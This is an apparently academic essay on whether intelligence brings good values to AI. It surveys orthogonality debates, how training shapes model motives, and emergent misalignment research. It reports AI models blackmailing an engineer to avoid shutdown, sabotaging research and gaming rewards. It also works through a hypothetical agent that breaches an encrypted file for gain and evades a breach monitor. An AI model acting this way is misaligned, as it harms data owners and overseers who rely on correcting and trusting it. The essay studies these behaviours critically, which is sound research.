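The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't simply see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, it had never been a paperclip maximiser, and its goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. But if every apparent change of goal shows that the agent had a different goal all along, no behaviour could show that a final goal was unstable. Häggström later admitted that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible.

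Häggström's argument shows that an agent which judges everything, including changes to itself, by the number of paperclips will normally go on wanting paperclips. If such an agent can also be as intelligent as we like, the possibility claim is true. The philosopher Leonard Dung has also defended the thesis. But Häggström gives no reason to think that the systems people build will judge everything by one fixed standard, and Müller and Cannon's question about reflection is still a good one for systems that don't.

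Häggström accepts that one combination of views would defeat his position, and calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act accordingly. The last condition is much stronger than ordinary internalism, on which moral judgements bring only some motive to act. Häggström is sceptical about the combination but doesn't rule it out. He concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without removing it, and puts that risk at around 10 per cent over the next hundred years. Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom, who considers what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure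 per kilogram.

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but all end at the same point if the Tall Order is right. Armstrong has argued against a single endpoint because designers who wanted some other goal would try to keep their systems from drifting away from it, and all of them would have to fail. A moderate number of endpoints is also possible, and his argument is less persuasive against that. An agent might then finish with a high w or a w of zero, depending partly on the goals it started with.

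## Three arguments that a more intelligent system would have better values

Where Häggström's paths end depends partly on whether becoming more intelligent pushes an agent towards good values. Some people think it must, or usually would. A sufficiently intelligent agent might discover moral truths that motivate whoever knows them. It might acquire a concern for others as it learns how the world works. Or it might be too intelligent to misunderstand what its makers wanted. These arguments rest on different premises and lead to different predictions about an agent that has a sealed file, the key and something to gain by reading it.

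### Moral truths that motivate

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weak points in Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence would want. One possible weak point was moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

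1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would necessarily be motivated to act morally.

Unlike the "Tall Order" that Häggström described later, this requires moral knowledge only to bring some motive, not to compel the agent to act.

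The premises are fairly popular among metaethicists, the philosophers who study what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. In it, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 25.88 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 11.40 per cent gave another answer. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with 41.18 per cent for internalism, 44.80 per cent for externalism and 16.74 per cent for something else. The survey didn't ask about moral scepticism, which would undermine the premise that moral truths are knowable, but Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates.

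The argument requires both realism and internalism, and these figures don't show how many people accept both. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap is between 6.53 per cent (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) and 41.18 per cent. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 27 per cent (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than other people to be externalists, so the true figure is probably below 27 per cent. Many internalists accept only the conditional version, and a superintelligence might not meet the condition.

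The premise about knowledge is also weaker than it looks, because a truth can be knowable without anyone having a reason to learn it. A paperclip maximiser would want to know what people *believe* about right and wrong, since people might get in its way, but it is less clear why it would need to know which of those beliefs are true. Similarly, a lawyer can study a judge to predict a ruling without asking whether the judge is right.

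Dung sets these doubts aside and grants the unconditional form of internalism. He argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements cause. Suppose that a system tells everyone that killing is wrong, writes excellent papers on the subject, and then turns all humans into paperclips without hesitation. Internalists can accept that this is possible. Their reply, which Dung calls "not comforting", is that the system never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, just as they say that an amoralist uses moral words without quite meaning them.

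His reply shows that "know" can mean either being able to answer moral questions correctly or sincerely making a moral judgement. Intelligence might well guarantee correct answers. But internalists tie motivation to sincere judgement, and by their own account a system that isn't moved hasn't made one. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that any system able to give the right answers also makes the judgement, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that.

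A defender could object that failing to make real moral judgements is itself an intellectual failing, which a superintelligence shouldn't have. Dung says that on all the internalist accounts, what disqualifies the amoralist is independent of his intelligence. That may not be true of Bromwich's account, on which the amoralist may lack competence with moral terms, since a superintelligence seems likely to have that competence. But the defender then has to explain why a system that uses moral terms flawlessly isn't competent with them, without simply pointing to its lack of moral motivation.

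An agent could therefore say that reading the sealed file would be wrong, be right about that, and still read it. If a philosopher then proved that the agent hadn't really judged the act wrong, the proof would make no difference to the owner. Even if every premise held, the argument would show only that w, the value the agent places on avoiding a breach, is above zero. An agent with a w of 1 still read the file when doing so offered an expected gain of 4 over honest search. The conclusion also depends on what the moral truths are, and opening this file may not be wrong.

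### What an intelligent system has to learn

The American philosopher Peter Railton proposes a link that doesn't depend on moral realism or internalism. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, asks how an artificial system could become sensitive to ethical concerns, by which he means able to detect ethically relevant features of a situation reliably and respond to them appropriately. If developers added this ability to a finished intelligence as an extra part, somebody else could presumably take it out again at no cost. Railton suggests that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence may instead have a common root, so that a system couldn't easily lose one without serious damage to the other. One can set out his reasoning like this:

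1. An agent becomes highly intelligent in a general way by learning from other agents and solving problems with them.
2. To do this, it has to represent their goals and beliefs from their side, trust them before it has proof that they deserve it, and return their cooperation.
3. These abilities and dispositions are much of what ethical sensitivity consists in.
4. So an agent that becomes highly intelligent in a general way will tend to become ethically sensitive too.

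The first two premises have a good deal of support for human beings. An infant who refused to trust her own eyes until she had evidence that they were reliable would never learn anything, because she would have to use her eyes to get the evidence. Railton thinks she also has to start by trusting the people around her without evidence, and become more selective as she finds out who is reliable. By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or reward. Two-year-olds are said to be about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems individually, but they can also join in a shared task and divide the proceeds, which even adult chimpanzees don't do spontaneously. Language would stop working if speakers weren't usually sincere and helpful.

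The third premise also has some support. Children who are better at understanding other minds tend to get on better with their peers and to cope better with conflict. Three- and four-year-olds in several cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. Brain imaging suggests that people make ethical judgements largely with a network of regions that they also use for remembering, imagining possible futures and inferring what others think, though Railton warns that it is too early for a definite picture. However, people can also use these abilities for bad ends, as a blackmailer does when she imagines her victim's future to work out how to threaten him.

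Railton's account of how a machine could have a kind of empathy without feelings shows the difficulty most clearly. The machine would have to model people's internal states and also "accord intrinsic weight" to their goals when choosing what to do. In the sealed file example, modelling people's internal states helps the agent estimate h, the harm that a breach would do, while the weight it gives their goals is v, how much it cares about each unit of harm. An agent that needs to predict people is under pressure to estimate h accurately, but predicting them doesn't require a positive v.

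Cooperation might give a more intelligent system better values even if prediction doesn't. Railton cites work in game theory showing that dispositions to cooperate first, without assurance that others will, and to reciprocate can spread through a population and resist invasion by opportunists. But an agent without these dispositions might still cooperate because it calculated that doing so was useful. Yudkowsky points out that an agent without curiosity could still investigate whatever was useful, and *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends this point to honour and friendship. An agent that cooperated by calculation would leave other people's files unopened only while their trust was worth more to it than the contents.

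Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up relying on calculation, but they allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Railton's argument for a default tendency requires little more than that possibility. He argues that a learner that practises cooperation because it is useful may come to value it, but he doesn't claim that every intelligent agent would.

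Railton's own evidence rules out a stronger claim. People with markedly "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent by conventional measures, and can succeed for a long time by taking advantage of others. Railton answers that it is easier to exploit a community that shares knowledge than to build one. In experimental games of trust, people who score high on Machiavellian traits are more likely to play the selfish strategy that simple economic theory recommends. No known human community mostly plays that way, and the communities that cooperate best depart from it the most. Self-driving cars would similarly learn faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

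This is a good answer for groups, but a system trained on human writing can learn what cooperative people have already discovered without cooperating with anyone, which puts it in something like the Machiavellian's position. The argument may therefore apply better to many systems that have to discover new things together than to one that learns from existing writing. Railton also points out that psychopaths have problems with attention and impulse control, and fail to foresee bad consequences even for themselves. That fits the idea that these abilities have a common root, but it would also fit a disorder that damages several separate abilities at once.

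Dung accepts that Railton's view is compatible with the letter of the orthogonality thesis. It conflicts with the thesis in spirit, because if superintelligent systems very probably had good goals, there would be much less to fear from them. (Superintelligence isn't Railton's main interest anyway. Kiener, in *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*, reports that he focuses on the partially intelligent systems already in use.)

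Dung replies, much as Häggström does to Müller and Cannon, that intelligence may bring skill in moral reasoning without bringing moral goals or any motive to adopt them. Dung answers the objection that people do revise their final goals by suggesting that an AI's final goal might be like a basic drive, such as the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. The comparison isn't very strong, since hunger strikers can at least overrule their drive for food.

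Dung's reply works better against Müller and Cannon than against Railton, who describes how a learner might get its goals. Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that having certain goals is a precondition for having or learning certain abilities. He thinks Railton doesn't attempt this, but Railton's idea of a common root is at least a sketch of how there might be such a precondition.

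Dung also draws evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and a reward function scores the results. Developers can train systems to score highly on almost any reward function, as long as the rewards don't come too rarely. If the reward function determines the goal, as Dung suggests, then skill and goals vary independently. Some programs trained to play video games collect points without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles forever. But a program needn't trust or cooperate with anybody to collect points in most such games, so Railton wouldn't expect any entanglement there. Railton's hypothesis is about systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to do that under just any reward function.

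Researchers could test the hypothesis by training a capable system to disregard people's interests. If there is a common root, the system should get noticeably worse at solving problems that don't involve ethics, particularly those it has to solve with others. If it performs as well as before, the connection is weak or absent in that kind of system. Researchers could also train two similar systems without moral instruction, one mostly on collaborative tasks and the other mostly on solitary ones, and see which takes more care of strangers in situations new to both. Finding that more capable products behave better would not be enough, since companies train their products to be both capable and well behaved.

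If Railton is right, an agent that has grown intelligent among people will usually give some weight to the sealed file's owner, but it may not give enough. Railton mentions that as children become socially sophisticated, they also become more attached to familiar people and to their own group, and the file may belong to a rival of the people the agent works with. Suppose the agent expects the breach to do a harm of 6 but counts harm to outsiders at half weight. Then w = 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is below the threshold of 4, so it reads the file. If the file belonged to someone in its own group, w would be 6 and the agent would leave the file alone.

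### Knowing what the makers meant

People often illustrate the danger of AI with a machine that takes its instructions too literally. The psychologist Gary Marcus imagined a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure that put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that was trained to recognise smiling faces and covered the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose ideas Yudkowsky was criticising, objected that this machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a human face from a tiny picture of one.

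Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, turned this objection into a general argument:

1. A system clever enough to be unstoppable would understand what its makers meant by the goal they gave it.
2. It would therefore see that they would not regard the dopamine drip as achieving that goal.
3. A system that saw this would not go through with the plan.
4. So a system clever enough to be unstoppable would not do such things.

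The dispute is almost entirely about the third premise. Loosemore defends it partly by arguing that an intelligent system would know that its concepts are vague, that its reasoning can go wrong and that new information can overturn its conclusions. If its programmers protested that the plan was insane, it ought to treat the protest as evidence of a mistake. It could continue only by assuming that its conclusions are beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

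Loosemore also argues that designers could include "checking code" which compares each plan with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but pointed out that a system told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a system that has to consult the programmers before acting wouldn't consult them about the rewiring. He accuses Yudkowsky of tacitly assuming that the machine would value efficiency above everything else. He thinks such stories also assume one kind of design, in which logical machinery works towards an explicitly stated goal. He says that nobody had built a system of general intelligence that way, and that the only existing general intelligences were seven billion human brains, which satisfy many weak constraints at once and are much less literal.

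Loosemore had made a version of the argument earlier, and Rob Bensinger answered it in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger is a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand its makers, perhaps better than they understood themselves, but denied that it would therefore do what they meant. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes his explanation that programmers have to write the system's first goals while they still understand human values poorly, and that those goals still determine what it does long after it understands human values better than they do. He argued that they can't simply tell it to adopt better values once it is clever enough, because they would have to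 code that instruction too.

The charge of infallibility doesn't apply to this reply. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains that the machine Yudkowsky has in mind would listen to the programmers' protests, understand them, and learn that the programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. But if the goal is to keep dopamine levels high, the protests are not evidence that the drip is failing, so even a machine that readily doubted its own reasoning would have no reason to stop.

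Each side is right about a different kind of system. If the designers have succeeded in making a system want to do what they mean, and ask when it isn't sure, it won't put them on a dopamine drip or rewire them, because neither would achieve its goal. Its intelligence helps only because it already has that goal. A system with some other goal could understand what the designers meant without wanting to do it. Loosemore thought the right priorities would be trivial to build in, whereas Bensinger thought that building them in was the problem.

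In *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, also part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who study evolutionary biology learn about the process that made them and what it selected for, but don't rush to donate to every sperm or egg bank. This shows that a creature can understand what shaped it without adopting the corresponding goal. The comparison is a less reliable guide to what developers can achieve, since evolution couldn't explain what it was selecting for or correct a person who had got it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite ChatGPT, which seems to know that people with psychosis should take their medicine and yet has talked some of them out of it. This is a gap between knowledge and conduct, but it may not reveal indifference, because a model might lose track of the user's illness in a long conversation.

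Even if Loosemore is right, the system he describes would serve the person instructing it without necessarily protecting the person who encrypted the data. Suppose a manager tells a system to find out what a rival firm will bid, and the rival's encrypted bid is on a shared drive with its key. A system that wants to do what she means will leave the file alone if she meant "by honest research", and open it if she meant "and open the file if you have to". Either way, it is faithful to her and gives no weight to the rival, whose wish for privacy is the reason for the encryption. If it leaves the file closed, it does so out of obedience to her, like the clerk who waits for the order to lapse.

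### What the older warnings had claimed

Barnett revived the dispute in 2023, when OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and generally did what people meant. He agreed that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had never doubted that a superintelligence would *understand* human values, and had always expected some extra difficulty in making it care. But he recalled that they had also described it as hard to specify, in a usable form, which outcomes are valuable. A system that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked, and Barnett judged its answers to be nearly as good as an average person's. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should now think it easier to make AI safe than they had before.

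Barnett supported his reading with older work by Yudkowsky and Soares. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device called the Outcome Pump grants wishes by making specified outcomes more probable. A man who wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building may get his wish without her surviving. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He said that researchers needed to design a good way for a system to learn human values and also ensure that it pursued what it had learnt. Barnett took this as evidence that MIRI had considered both tasks difficult.

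Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the story about wishes was meant to show that human values are complicated, and that it is harder and more dangerous to get something complicated into a system's preferences than something simple. He distinguished sharply between what a system can predict and what it prefers, and he regarded GPT-4's good answers as evidence only about prediction. Soares had likewise written that of course an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

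Bensinger conceded more, saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general scientific ability, and that this had changed some of their thinking about AI. The concession matters because his answer to Loosemore had relied partly on the order of events. If a system comes to understand human values only once it is too powerful to correct, its makers can't use that understanding to choose its goals. GPT-4 understood a good deal about human values while people could still retrain it or switch it off. Understanding human values doesn't by itself make a system care about them, but developers may be able to use that understanding to make it care.

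It is much less clear how they would do so. One participant suggested that a program could ask GPT what is good, so that a very short instruction would now point to something close to human values. Another replied that telling a program to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is also a short instruction, and that it solves nothing. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that decides and use the same knowledge.

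Both sides' points fit the sealed file example. Suppose an agent uses a language model to rate how bad a breach would be, and the rating is 8. The agent multiplies this by a weight c, so the breach counts against reading the file by w = 8c. Barnett's evidence concerns whether 8 is about right, while Yudkowsky's reply concerns c. If c = 0.25, then w is 2, and an agent that would gain 4 by reading the file reads it despite having excellent moral advice.

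Good advice can also fail when an agent searches hard enough for exceptions. Suppose the agent refuses to do anything the model flags as wrong, and considers 1,000 ways of getting the answer, 900 of which involve a breach. If the model misses one breach in a hundred, 9 of them pass. If breaches work better than honest methods and the agent picks whatever works best, it will pick one of those 9, even though the model catches 99 per cent of breaches. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since the older warnings seemed to require only that. Perhaps they did, but people with ordinary judgement don't usually search through a thousand options for a breach they would fail to recognise as wrong.

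A year later Barnett admitted that he had written carelessly, and restated his point as a claim about how AI systems behave. Around 2015, he said, many people worried that an AI would follow its stated goal rigidly, to disastrous extremes. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, and he considered this evidence against the older picture, regardless of what anyone had believed about AI's comprehension. One commenter on the original post had already gone further and said that current models do care about our preferences. The commenter thought the difficulty had always been to make powerful systems care *robustly*, so that they don't also care about conflicting things, apply what they learnt correctly in new situations, and don't break down under much greater pressure to achieve something.

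| What a system can do | With the sealed file | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what people would approve of | Foresees that the owner would object | Yudkowsky, who says he always expected it |
| Say openly which outcomes are good | Tells anyone who asks that reading it would be wrong | Barnett in 2023, as something MIRI had thought hard |
| Usually do what its user meant | Reads it or not, as the user intended | Barnett a year later |
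| Care robustly about people's preferences | Leaves it closed even for a very large gain | Critics who say this was always the hard part |

The quotations Barnett collected strongly suggest that at least some people at MIRI had worried about how to specify human values. They don't show that the worry that a system might understand those values without caring about them was invented afterwards, since Bensinger's 2013 essay already had it in the title. This dispute over the older warnings hardly matters for the encrypted file. A model that can say why the owner encrypted the file has met only the first two descriptions in the table, and Barnett's restated claim is about the intentions of users, who are often not the owners.

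Another commenter asked Yudkowsky how he knew that GPT-4 predicted human preferences without sharing them. Developers had trained it to produce answers that people approved of, and such training may change what a model is disposed to do as well as what it can predict.

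## How language models acquire knowledge and motives

Training for approval may change what a model is disposed to do, depending on what the training adjusts and what it rewards. A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, it can't predict anything and has no preferences. Developers set the weights in stages, and each stage can teach the model something different about the purpose of encryption and what to do with an encrypted file.

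### Predicting text

In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability r to the token that came next, its error is −ln r, which is zero when r is 1 and grows as r falls. The training program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

To predict a cryptography textbook, a model has to learn how ciphers work. To predict news reports about leaked medical files, it has to learn what patients fear, and to predict essays on privacy, it has to learn what reasons people give against reading other people's messages. Pre-training can therefore teach a model to explain how encryption works, what it is for and why confidentiality matters to people. It doesn't require the model to treat the data owner's wishes as a reason for anything, because at this stage the model only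 predicts text.

Prediction also rewards a model for being accurate about wrongdoing. Suppose that characters in spy novels who find a sealed letter read it 80 per cent of the time. A model that expected only 2 per cent of them to read it, as it might in an office manual, would have an average error of

−0.8 ln 0.02 − 0.2 ln 0.98 ≈ 3.13,

while a model that expected 80 per cent would have an average error of

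−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

Training favours a model that can tell a manual from a novel and continue either one. It can write as a scrupulous clerk or as a blackmailer. It makes little sense to ask how much weight the model gives to confidentiality until something determines which character it is writing as.

### Imitating an assistant

Developers next use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as they would like. They calculate the error as before, but the model now has to predict what a helpful and decent assistant would write. The examples can include an assistant that declines to open somebody's private file and explains why. These conversations mainly teach the model which character to write as, and add little to what it already knows about encryption.

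The same training examples can fit several motives. An assistant that leaves a thousand sealed files alone may be respecting the owners or obeying company policy, and a model that imitates it perfectly could carry either motive into new situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) showed that what a model reads before fine-tuning can determine how it generalises. Two models received the same fine-tuning conversations, in which an assistant preferred certain cheeses. One model had first read synthetic documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, while the other had read documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, each model applied the value from its own documents to new questions.

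Preferences about cheese are a simple case, and the model gives up nothing by choosing an affordable product. But the experiment shows that an explanation can affect what a model learns from examples of conduct. Two models trained on the same thousand examples of files being left sealed might therefore learn different things if one had read why people want privacy and the other had read only the company's rules.

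### Rewards for results

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers and actions more probable. When the scores come from human feedback, a second model usually supplies them by estimating which answers people would prefer. This feedback can teach the language model that people disapprove of answers that explain how to read a partner's messages. But it rewards what people approve of when they see it, and they may not see how the model found its answer. In tasks such as programming, an automatic check often scores only the result.

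The sealed file example shows what such a check would encourage. Reading the file gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and honest search with probability 0.5. Suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1, and let x be the probability that the model goes for the file. Its expected reward is

0.9x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.4x,

which rises with x. Training therefore pushes the model towards reading the file, however well it understands why the owner encrypted it.

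But the strength of the push depends on how often the model already tries the file. In a simple version of the method, training adjusts a number θ that sets the model's chance of trying the file, x = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The push on θ is the slope of the expected reward, 0.4x(1 − x). This is 0.1 at x = 0.5 but only about 0.008 at x = 0.02, roughly a thirteenth as strong, because the model rarely tries the file and so is rarely rewarded for it. Good habits from earlier stages can therefore last for some time under rewards that would eventually undermine them.

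A penalty would help if somebody could detect the breaches. Suppose a monitor catches a fraction d of them and deducts 1 point each time. The average reward for trying to access the file is then 0.9 − d, so training favours honest search only if d is above 0.4. Even then, the model could improve its score by learning to avoid the monitor.

A model may also misbehave because its training never covered the situation. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests that placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause in Anthropic's own models and concluded that rewards had probably not taught them to do this. Nearly all of the relevant training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations, while the tests gave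 the model tools and a task to do on its own. They think the model took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would.

Two of their results support this explanation. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also made misconduct less common, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. This suggests that the model's good conduct was partly tied to one character in one kind of setting, although it could presumably have identified blackmail as wrong whatever the AI was called.

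### The case that knowledge and values arrive together

Since models learn about people's values from the same text that teaches them everything else, perhaps they can't acquire the knowledge without the values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues for something close to this. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that deals with the real world can't examine every possible course of action, so it needs some way of picking out the few that are relevant.
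2. Language models do this by generating what would plausibly come next in human writing.
3. What people plausibly write depends on their values as well as their knowledge.
4. So language models select their answers by both at once, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

To support the first step, Heylighen counts the possible answers to a single question. If an answer has 500 words and each comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000^500 = 10^2000 of them, far too many for any computer to evaluate. A model avoids this by evaluating only likely continuations. Heylighen then returns to the paperclip maximiser. He says that a very capable language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never suggest using human flesh as raw material, even if it knew of a chemical process that would work, because no sensible plan that people have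 written contains anything like that.

The argument explains why language models seldom propose monstrous ways to achieve ordinary goals. It is less persuasive about encryption, because people often write about reading other people's messages. Readers often sympathise with the detectives, worried parents, journalists and employers who do it. Heylighen thinks public documents are very unlikely to contain criminal plans and typically condemn such acts. He overlooks a great deal of fiction, and Kutasov and colleagues blame fiction for some of the misconduct they studied.

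The first step also proves less than he needs. An intelligent system must have some way of ignoring what is irrelevant, but it needn't be ethical. The codebreaker judges very well which messages are relevant enough to attack, and gives no weight to the senders' wishes. Bostrom can accept the conclusion too, since his thesis is only about what is possible.

Heylighen says that language models have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". Living things have drives of their own because they evolved to keep themselves alive, whereas a language model takes its goals from its users. He infers that such models have no motive to dominate people. But he accepts that a model might harm someone else while trying to help its user, for example by digging up incriminating material about the user's boss, and he recommends training models to refuse such things. Models would need that training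 less if values came with knowledge as reliably as the main argument implies.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a related argument about language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. Programmers who had to write a goal as a formula could easily leave out something important. But language models have a good deal of moral understanding, and the two philosophers argue that this makes them much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this argument against the fear that a system will take its instructions disastrously literally. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and said that its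 goal was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

Like Barnett's argument from GPT-4, this is evidence against the old picture of a machine that knows only its formula, but it is weaker evidence about motives. Thorstad named the terrible plan and asked for an opinion of it, and a model's stated opinion of a plan may not match what it does when the plan would help it. Thorstad also needs only the modest conclusion that such systems will care enough about people not to disempower humanity. An agent could care more than enough to meet that standard and still open a sealed file for a gain of 4.

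### Training that changes conduct broadly

A little training on a narrow subject can change a model's conduct in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This suggests that a model's values aren't firmly attached to its knowledge.

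*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to get money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had received no safety training, so it doesn't depend on undoing that training.

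The researchers also rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for giving inaccurate answers. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information than thousands of written examples, but this model also became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". The researchers concluded that the training had probably activated something the model had already learnt.

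To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they interpreted as a toxic persona, became more active in the misaligned models. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the misaligned models improved their answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Increasing a single feature made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

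After training on a few thousand bad answers about cars, GPT-4o probably still knew that robbing banks is wrong. The training more likely changed which character it wrote as than its knowledge of right and wrong. An experiment on another model, described in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), supports this. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers had already identified a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty. When they pushed the misaligned model's activity in that direction, its rate of misaligned answers fell to between 20 and 25 per cent, and it did better on a test of honesty than the original model. So the misaligned model still represented honesty in much the same way, but its answers reflected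 it less.

In the sealed file example, this would mean that training changed v, the weight the model gives to the harm a breach would do, but left h, its estimate of that harm, roughly the same. For a model playing a villain, v might even be negative, so a more accurate estimate of the harm would make its conduct worse.

Emergent misalignment is also evidence that a model's knowledge and values are connected. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o recommended counterfeiting, which nobody had taught it to do. It apparently generalised in this way because it had learnt from human writing that the same sort of character gives both kinds of advice. If so, a model's knowledge of what people consider good and bad helps to determine which of its behaviours change together. Training that made a model careful with other people's money might then also make it more careful with their files.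 Developers might therefore be able to teach respect for privacy indirectly, but only if the training reliably selects the right character.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the training method in Qwen2.5 models. Wang and colleagues found that advice written by people, rather than generated by a model, caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

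The claim that misaligned models recover easily is more doubtful. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first saw recovery after only 40 examples. The model also seemed to resist further attempts to misalign it. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They still reproduced the original effect, but a measure that changes with the length of the training answers may reflect writing style as well as a change in values.

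### Recognising harm and refusing

Research on models' internal activity also bears on whether recognising harm is the same as acting on it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with seven or eight billion weights each. Earlier researchers had found a direction in models' internal activity that controls whether they refuse a request, and many had assumed it represented the model's judgement that the request was harmful.

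Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the last token of the user's request, and again slightly later, at the end of the whole prompt. At each point they calculated the average activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then compared these averages with the activity for requests that the model wrongly accepted or refused. At the end of the request, the activity for wrongly accepted harmful requests was mostly closer to the harmful average, and the activity for wrongly refused harmless requests was mostly closer to the harmless one. By the end of the prompt this had reversed, and the activity depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse.

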